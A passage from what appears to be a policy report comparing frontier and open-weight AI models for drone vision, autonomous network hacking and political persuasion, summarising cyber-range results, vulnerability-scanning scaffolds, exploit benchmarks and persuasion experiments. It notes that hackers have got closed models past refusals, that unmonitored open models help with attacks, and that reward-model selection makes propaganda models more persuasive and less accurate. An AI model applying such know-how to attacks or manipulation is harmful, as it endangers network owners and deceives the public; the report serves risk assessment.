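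The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try but averaged only about 86 percent on the strict score. A model that is right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only an 85 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. Errors accumulate in the same way for a drone that has to judge hundreds of scenes on its own.

Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31 percent) or miscounted objects (23 percent), and they repeatedly had difficulty with partly hidden or overlapping objects. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a strict score of 98 percent in mathematics and symbol tasks and 90 percent in vision. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83 and 62 percent.

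The 73 percent is a little less striking than it sounds, because 58 percent of the questions included a picture. Another limitation is that an AI model sorted the errors by cause, although a second model arrived at almost the same share. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how often these models fail on ordinary pictures.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. Some reasoning still seems necessary, since the overall strict score of a smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, fell from 45 percent at high effort to 8 percent with no reasoning. A slow onboard chip is therefore still a handicap, but a faster one that allowed much longer reasoning would probably do little to reduce vision errors.

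Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found that models failed more often on harder pictures. They used 2,876 visual questions that three people had each independently answered correctly, and removed those that were easy for models. With three tries at each question, the best of eight models solved 65.6 percent overall and 27.5 percent of the counting questions. The three open-weight models solved between 24 and 42 percent overall.

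Neither test used military images or included a narrow detector, so they can't show which kind of model would find more tanks. But they suggest that a frontier model, even if it could fit on a drone, would not be enough to make the drone's vision reliable.

### GovAI's forecast

The most direct study of the question is *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy institute. It compares the performance of today's AI systems with that of human drone operators. It then compares the computing needs of different models with the size, weight and power that drones can spare, and uses trends in model efficiency to estimate when a model as capable as today's best could fit on board.

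GovAI finds that no current general-purpose system matches a human operator in both ability and speed. Small models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complex tasks and decisions of a real battlefield. Large models can make complex decisions in context, but their reliability in varied conditions is unproven, and they are too slow for many of the fast tasks in flying a drone. GovAI still expects armies to field imperfect systems, especially for non-lethal work or where no civilians or friendly troops are nearby. It also advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

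The paper's forecast is that most drones will be unable to carry a model as good as today's best until at least one to three years after the paper's publication, or late 2027 to late 2029. This assumes that hardware limits stay roughly the same and that models keep getting more efficient at the recent rate.

This rough estimate of the improvement needed uses illustrative figures, not GovAI's. If today's frontier performance needs 500 gigabytes, the model would have to halve in size six times to fit in 8 gigabytes. That means halving every six months to get there in three years, or every two months to get there in one. Fitting in a 64-gigabyte module would take three halvings, or one a year over three years. The answer therefore depends heavily on which drones count as "most drones". GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive drones and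 on drones that use a computer elsewhere, while cheap mass-produced ones lag behind.

Nvidia's head of robotics was more optimistic. He said in August 2026 that small and medium models had reached the accuracy of the previous year's largest ones, which would put the delay near the short end of GovAI's range. But he named no test, and Nvidia sells the boards. He also said these compact models usually have 5 to 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory of the product he was announcing.

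The forecast estimates only when a drone could physically carry such a model. GovAI stresses that, to be useful in combat, the model will also need to perform better at drone tasks and respond faster. A model that matches today's frontier models at mathematics and programming could fit on a drone and still be poor at judging which of two vehicles is in front.

If the forecast is right, it weakens the frontier claim, because even the richest army's small drones will carry general models at least one to three years behind the frontier. Airframe limits apply to everyone, so they narrow the advantage of having the best model in a data centre. Some advantage remains, because a richer side can buy larger drones, and a company with a frontier model can use it to train a better small model.

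That company also has to be willing to supply the result. The leading American developers keep their weights private, so drone makers can't adapt those models to military data. GovAI adds that these developers give little priority to models that run outside data centres, and may not allow their models into combat zones for fear that someone will steal the weights. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese. GovAI worries that the US military may have to choose between Chinese models, which could introduce vulnerabilities, and American ones that may be worse.

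These facts are fairly favorable to sanctioned states and armed groups, which can download the Chinese models without anyone's permission. Open models generally trail the frontier, but on a small drone they compete only with other models that fit there. The hardware is also hard to deny to these groups and states, as the Jetsons in Russian drones show, and GovAI notes that competing suppliers claim more computing power, better efficiency or lower prices. They do depend on Chinese developers continuing to release their weights, which the developers could stop doing at any time.

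### Frontier models in the workshop

A frontier model far too large to run on a drone can help write the drone's software. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested this with a small drone that had to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, divided the job into five parts: building a map from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It asked 15 models released over about two years to write software for each part. The baseline was software that Andon's staff, who know AI but are not full-time roboticists, had written with the help of coding agents.

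Newer models got steadily further. The best, Claude Fable 5, beat the standard on four of the five parts in its best attempts and on three on average. On the real drone, it detected and followed the person noticeably better than the staff's software did. But its mapping was poor, and it flew the drone at a wall it mistook for a doorway. Anthropic sells Claude, but Andon ran the tests and did not give Anthropic access to them. The drone flew slowly in a single office with few people around, conditions very different from those on a battlefield.

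Known algorithms exist for all five parts. The models chose, adapted and combined them, which a competent engineer can also do. This suggests that frontier coding tools mostly save skilled labour and time, and don't yet enable drones that nobody could otherwise build. The saving is a convenience for a country with many engineers, but an insurgent group with one self-taught programmer might gain much more.

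Researchers worked this way for *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), using coding tools based on Claude to write drone control software and then reviewing and testing the code themselves. AI agents can also help with the memory problem. Nvidia has released instructions for agents to trim the software on its boards, which it says cuts the job from weeks to days. One customer, which makes retail systems, saved up to 4 gigabytes and could move from a 16-gigabyte module to an 8-gigabyte one, a saving that would matter more to a drone maker.

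Drone developers have less certain access to these tools than to a detector. GovAI reports that safeguards on frontier models make it harder for drone developers to use them to write code for military autonomy. It suggests that AI companies offer vetted American defence firms coding tools with fewer restrictions, and watch for adversaries using coding agents to develop drones. Tucker (2026) reports in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* that AI companies are already warning about Russia. But civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge that software for finding and following a person can help both rescue teams and spies.

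It is also unclear how far behind the frontier a coding model can be and still do this work. In Project Pilot, the best model's average attempts were about as good as the best attempts of models from some six months earlier. A team with an older model could therefore make up part of the difference by trying several times and keeping the version that works. But all 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the results don't show how an open-weight model would do. Raffel reports that such models come close to the late-2025 frontier in coding, which suggests that the gap may be small for routine drone software. The gap could matter more when the enemy changes its jamming or decoys and the side that rewrites its code first gains a few weeks' advantage.

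## Laboratory tests of hacking skill

Breaking into a computer network takes several kinds of work. Hackers first need a flaw, or vulnerability, in some software. Then they need an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never intended, such as run the hackers' commands. An exploit usually gives access to only one machine, so they still have to collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine until they reach the files or controls they want. Much of the argument over whether hacking needs frontier models comes from treating success at one of these jobs as success at all of them.

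### Short tasks and cyber ranges

One of the two main ways to measure hacking skill is to give the model short tasks, each with one isolated problem, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has 96 of these tasks. It grades them by how much experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest are for technical people who know little about security, such as data analysts, and the hardest are for experts with ten years in the field.

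A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In an AISI range called The Last Ones, the model begins with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

A range is closer to a real operation mainly because errors accumulate over its steps, as they would for a drone that judges many scenes on its own. If a model had one try at each step and succeeded 95 percent of the time, it would complete a 32-step attack in only 19 percent of runs. At 99 percent per step, it would complete 72 percent. Two models with almost equal scores on short tasks can therefore have very different scores on a range. In practice a model can retry a step, but it then has to detect that it failed and keep track of what it has already tried.

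Ranges still leave out a lot. The Last Ones, for example, has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the model to find.

### The July 2026 comparison

The most direct test of open-weight models against closed ones is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

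The open models did worse on long attacks. Each had ten runs at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job. People who have only open models could probably fix the second problem more easily, with a better scaffold or a person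 who steps in at the right moment. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

The open models were much cheaper. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help a lot if DeepSeek sometimes succeeded, but not if it got stuck at the same point every time.

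A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

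Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who ran it 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be 1 percent or 40 percent. On a real network, each failed run also gives the defenders a chance to notice. Criminals can accept that risk because they can move on to another victim, but a military unit that needs to get into one particular headquarters can't switch targets, so it has more to gain from a reliable model.

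### Small models and the Mythos flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It gave access only to selected organisations, which were to find and repair flaws in important software. Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, doubted that such work needed a restricted model. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

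All eight models spotted the first flaw, a 17-year-old mistake in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger take over a machine. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens. But the mistake is a well-known type. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, though Kimi K2 got part of the way. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, declared the faulty OpenBSD code sound.

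After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then tried the repaired code on seven of the models. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once, while the other four wrongly flagged it every time. The perfect score on the original flaw may therefore partly reflect a tendency to report a flaw whenever a model is asked to look for one.

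A modest rate of false alarms can make a scanner nearly useless. Suppose a program has 35,000 files, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches 70 percent of the faulty files and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will report 14 real flaws and about 1,750 false ones. A defender has to pay people to read through all these reports. An attacker can check a report by trying to build an exploit, but small models are much worse at building exploits.

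### How much the hints helped

The main objection to Fort's test is that he did the hard part for the models by picking out the faulty function. Most of the work of finding a flaw in an operating system is deciding where in millions of lines of code to look. Some of his prompts also hinted at what kind of behaviour to consider. Fort acknowledges both points and says the scores are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a fully automatic search.

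Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection by giving models the whole file and simply asking them to find the vulnerability. It gave three leading commercial models and two that it classed as open-source eight tries each. None of the five found either flaw reliably. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times, and Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the faulty function, all three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus matched the best two of them in six tries out of eight.

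This supports the objection but gives little support to the frontier claim. The experiment shows that narrowing the search matters a great deal. It does not show that a stronger public model makes narrowing unnecessary, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also failed on whole files. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview. It also sells code-scanning software, and it concluded that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code.

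Fort answers the objection by arguing that any good scaffold narrows the search, including the one Anthropic built around Mythos Preview, which ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws. To show that cheap models could do this work without a person choosing the code, Fort built a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that uses a small model to examine every file. The model first writes a security briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. The scanner then uses a second request to look for flaws and several further rounds to try to weed out false alarms.

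The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs with GPT-OSS-20b and in all three with GPT-OSS-120b when given the file that contained it. Neither model flagged the repaired version in any run. Fort then ran the scanner over the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. Hundreds of reports remained after filtering. His team reviewed the 30 or 40 most promising with help from coding assistants, and some were real flaws that nobody had reported before. Model use for all the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

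The scanner's results answer the objection for simpler flaws. But Fort reports no success in rediscovering the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and expects the scanner to miss many of the complex flaws that AISLE's full product has found. People and stronger coding tools also did some of the final checking, and the $100 doesn't include the full cost of that work.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who blogs as clearbluejar repeated the exercise with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both models seemed at first to miss the flaw in a scan of about 50 FreeBSD files. On repeated runs over the faulty file, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other model's report of it survived the checking rounds in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were a bigger problem. One full scan produced 30 supposedly valid reports, of which only one described a real defect,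 and it wasn't the flaw clearbluejar was looking for. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 reports to five. clearbluejar designed that stage knowing which flaw should survive it, so it might do less well on an unfamiliar program. All of this work cost about $12.

Newly discovered flaws are better evidence because nobody can hint at an answer they don't know. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher describes a scaffold in which one AI agent keeps a running journal and decides which specialised agent should work next. With it, the open-weight GLM-5.1 and older commercial models found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The researcher designed the scaffold and is partly making a case for it, but a new flaw is a real result regardless of who reports it.

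AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's thesis that the system around a model matters more than the model, because it sells such systems. It has since advertised that it found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had reported none. This is good evidence for the value of expert scaffolding but weaker evidence for small models, because AISLE uses many models, which have included Anthropic's.

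The ranking of models also depends on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested a class of website flaw that lets users see other people's records. An open-weight model costing $4.29 a run found more of these flaws than Mythos, with fewer false alarms. Semgrep cautions that it graded Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, from Vidoc Security, which also sells security tools, reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD finding, but that only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one and neither fully reproduced two others. Small models seem to find common flaws well enough, while the advantage of larger ones depends on how unusual the flaw is.

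### From a flaw to a working exploit

Models differ much more in their ability to turn flaws into exploits than in their ability to find flaws. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. A test of flaw-finding alone would have missed most of this difference.

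Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried Mythos Preview on its own software, noticed a similar change. Earlier models would find an interesting flaw, explain well why it mattered and then stop. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit. This affects defenders, who often leave minor flaws unrepaired because they assume nobody can do much with them.

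Anthropic sells Mythos and gave Cloudflare access to it, so neither account is fully independent. But UK AISI and CAISI found a similar gap with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. Models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and are scored on how far they get towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which attackers can run any code, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

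Fort's results are compatible with these. His small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some suggested plausible approaches, but he never asked them to build and run an exploit. None came up with the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a tight limit on space. Fort suggests that the strongest models may pull ahead in this kind of invention, though he expects tools would narrow the difference. He also thinks defenders rarely need full exploits. That is a fair reply for a company that repairs software, but an attacker usually needs one.

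Frontier models have improved further since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish between stronger models. Older tests had a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that several early comparisons put GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview partly because both were near the top of the scale, and that harder tests later showed large differences. An actor who relies on the older scores could easily underestimate what it loses by using a weaker model.

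Open-weight models may be catching up at this stage as well. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the new model's training. That lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous model had scored only 33 percent. General progress in coding and reasoning apparently increased hacking skill far more than removing the material reduced it.

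### Hardened networks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a company network that follows many of the practices security experts recommend. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody deliberately put an attack path in the range. The aim was to see whether a model could discover one by itself, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

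AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

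The conditions favored the attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no defenders were active in the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so these advantages alone do not explain the newer models' success. But they make it hard to predict how the newer models would fare against an alert security team.

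Scores on short tasks did little to predict such a large difference between the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 100 percent of its isolated network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94 percent. For finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100 and 85 percent. For evading detection, they were almost equal, at 52 and 51 percent. The similar evasion scores matter for real operations because Zero Energy did not penalise noisy activity that defenders might detect. Irregular also found in September that GPT-6 Astra could not break into its fully hardened targets, so Zero Energy, which follows many good security practices, may still have more openings than a target with the best defences.

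AISI has since tried Moonshot's newer model on Zero Energy and two easier ranges, Doing Life and Doing Life Advanced. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June 2026 that is about four and a half months older. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details. Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. In Doing Life Advanced, the machines also have up-to-date software, and the model has to break in from outside through a website the designers left vulnerable. The table shows the number of runs in which each model completed the attack.

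| Range | Defences | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two most reliable by July 2026: 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Basic protections, with a planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | As above, but patched and attacked from outside | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 0 of 10 |
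| Zero Energy | Strong, with no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | Claude Mythos 5: 0 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

There were too few runs for three successes against two to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better hacker. A model that fails twelve times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 20 percent. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between no successes in twelve runs and twelve successes in twelve. Zero Energy separates the strongest models of late 2026 from an open-weight model released the same autumn.

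### Which steps need the frontier

Cheap models can already find common flaws if a scaffold directs them and false alarms are filtered out. The best open-weight models can also take over a network with weak or basic defences in some runs, and each success by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in model use. In June, the security analyst Tom Uren wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore", but that open models could not yet run a fully automatic campaign. The Kimi results have weakened the second claim, at least for poorly protected targets that nobody is actively defending.

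So far, only frontier models have broken into well-secured networks with no known way in. Until recently, they were also the only models that could write the most serious exploits for a modern browser. It is unclear whether that is still true, because AISI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit writing.

The obstacle to a poor actor doing the harder jobs is access to a model without safeguards, not price. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy cost less than Nvidia's $249 developer kit for a drone computer. The public version may refuse or report such work, although hackers have gotten some closed models to help with real attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and nobody can monitor a copy that runs on a private machine.

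How much the remaining gap between open and closed models hinders a weak belligerent depends on its targets. Open models can probably already break into a neglected server in an enemy ministry or supply company. AISI expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026 during 2027. By then, anyone who downloads such a model may be able to break into a network like Zero Energy, unless its owners have used the delay to find and fix its vulnerabilities.

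## Persuasion experiments across model sizes

A persuasion test has to measure people's opinions and compare them with those of a group given no argument, whereas a hacking test only has to check whether the model controls the network. The best evidence on model size comes from two large studies led by Kobi Hackenburg, an Oxford researcher who also works at AISI. One tested single written messages and the other conversations.

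### Single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. In April and May 2024 they recruited 25,982 American adults. Some read one of these messages, some read a message by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the policy.

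A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger model's size ÷ smaller model's size)

A model ten times as large therefore gains about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds as many points as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, even though the second step adds ten times as many parameters.

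Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. That seems too strong, since the 2.9 points from their own formula is half the average effect. Direct comparisons between models support the conclusion better. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4-Turbo, the two frontier models in the test. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

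The team also looked for the reason larger models did better. Messages were more persuasive when they were coherent, on topic and on the intended side of the issue. Length, readability and emotional or moral language did not reliably predict persuasion. The smallest models often failed to meet the first three criteria, while the frontier models always met them. After adjusting for whether messages met these criteria, the team found no significant effect of model size. They had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that writing a propaganda message is a threshold use, and that 7-billion-parameter models had reached the threshold by 2024.

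### Conversations with 19 models

In a conversation a model has to answer objections, which might give better models a larger advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. They ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper's total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 people who took part. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and argued for 707 positions on political issues.

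Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. For example, if the control group ended at 60 and the others at 69, the effect would be 9 points.

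Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages written by the same models. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

To isolate the effect of size, the team post-trained a set of open-weight models in the same way on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training compute increased the shift in opinion by 1.8 points. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points, Llama 3.1 8B by 5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B by 8.7. GPT-4o moved it by 8.4, so an actor with enough hardware could already download a model that was just as persuasive. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest Llama takes up about 200 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop, but a propaganda office could run it on a server.

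The pattern did not hold among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, where a tenfold increase in computing power added an estimated 0.3 points and the true figure could plausibly be zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok-3 at 9.1, although outside estimates suggest that those two models used several times as much computing power.

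### Size against post-training

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points. From this trend, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the frontier models of the time would be 3.19 points more persuasive than they were. The two versions of GPT-4o, which they believe to be equal in size, differed by 3.50 points, so OpenAI apparently gained more from changing the post-training than it could expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

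"About as much" would be safer than "more". The 3.50 figure includes conversations in which the team had added its own persuasion training to both versions. Without those conversations, the difference was 3.15 points, slightly below the estimate for 100 times the computing power. That estimate has a plausible range of roughly 2.1 to 4.3 points and assumes that the trend continues far beyond any model tested.

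This result counts against the idea that persuasion depends on enormous models, but it doesn't fully support the case for modest systems. OpenAI keeps its post-training methods secret, so an actor limited to downloaded models can't copy them. Whether such an actor falls behind depends on how much more persuasive it can make those models by itself.

### How a small model caught up

The team tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first, training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, made no significant difference.

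The second was reward modelling, which left the persuader itself unchanged and added a second AI model, the reward model, to judge its replies. The team trained the reward model to predict the effect of a reply, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. At each of its turns, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

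The table shows the effect of a conversation in percentage points.

| Model | Experiment | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Second | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Second | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Third | 11.8 | 12.7 |

With the judge's help, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was more persuasive than an unaided model 50 times its size and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it was still much less persuasive than the March 2025 version. The commercial models gained less from the judge, perhaps because each one's candidate replies were more alike, which gave the judge less to choose from.

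Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But their judge was a version of GPT-4o that they had adapted through OpenAI's service. The small model therefore relied on a frontier company's model for every reply, and OpenAI could have cut off a user it disapproved of. An open-weight judge might work as well, but the experiment did not test one.

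The training data would also be an obstacle, because a sanctioned state would have to find tens of thousands of people in an enemy country who will chat and then honestly report their opinions. Paying them would be much easier. At £12 an hour, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which such a state could easily afford.

### Prompts, personal data and false claims

Anyone with a model can make it more persuasive at no cost by changing its instructions. The team gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective set told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, and produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare request to be as persuasive as possible.

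Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, even when the model had the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. A weak actor would apparently lose little by lacking stolen voter files or social media data.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. The team used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 of these claims and rated 81 percent as accurate. Human fact-checkers gave similar ratings on a sample. But the methods that increased persuasion generally reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Reward modelling made the Llama models about 2 percentage points less accurate.

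The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. So a propagandist who doesn't care about truth gains little by lying deliberately and loses little by using an inaccurate model. A propagandist who needs to stay credible with foreign journalists or allied governments has more reason to want a larger model, because among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. But size alone did not guarantee accuracy, since more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama.

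### Experiments with newer models

Newer frontier models persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation.

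The advantage came from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team held the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. This is encouraging for users of modest systems, since a small model can also write long replies quickly. But the team tested no small or open-weight models, so it is unclear whether one could make equally convincing claims. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims, and whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

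*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven commercial models. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees for state residents rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation with a model and by 13.5 after a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so the comparison partly reflects how long people spent with each. These figures are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they can't be compared with points on Hackenburg's 100-point scale.

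The commercial models differed a good deal in persuasiveness. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7 percent of people and Grok 4 shifted 10.7 percent. Instructions to use facts and evidence made both models more persuasive but cut GPT-5's average effect across the two issues from 20.4 to 11.0. A propaganda unit that copied the best instruction from the Science study could make its model much less persuasive, so it would need to test the instruction on people first.

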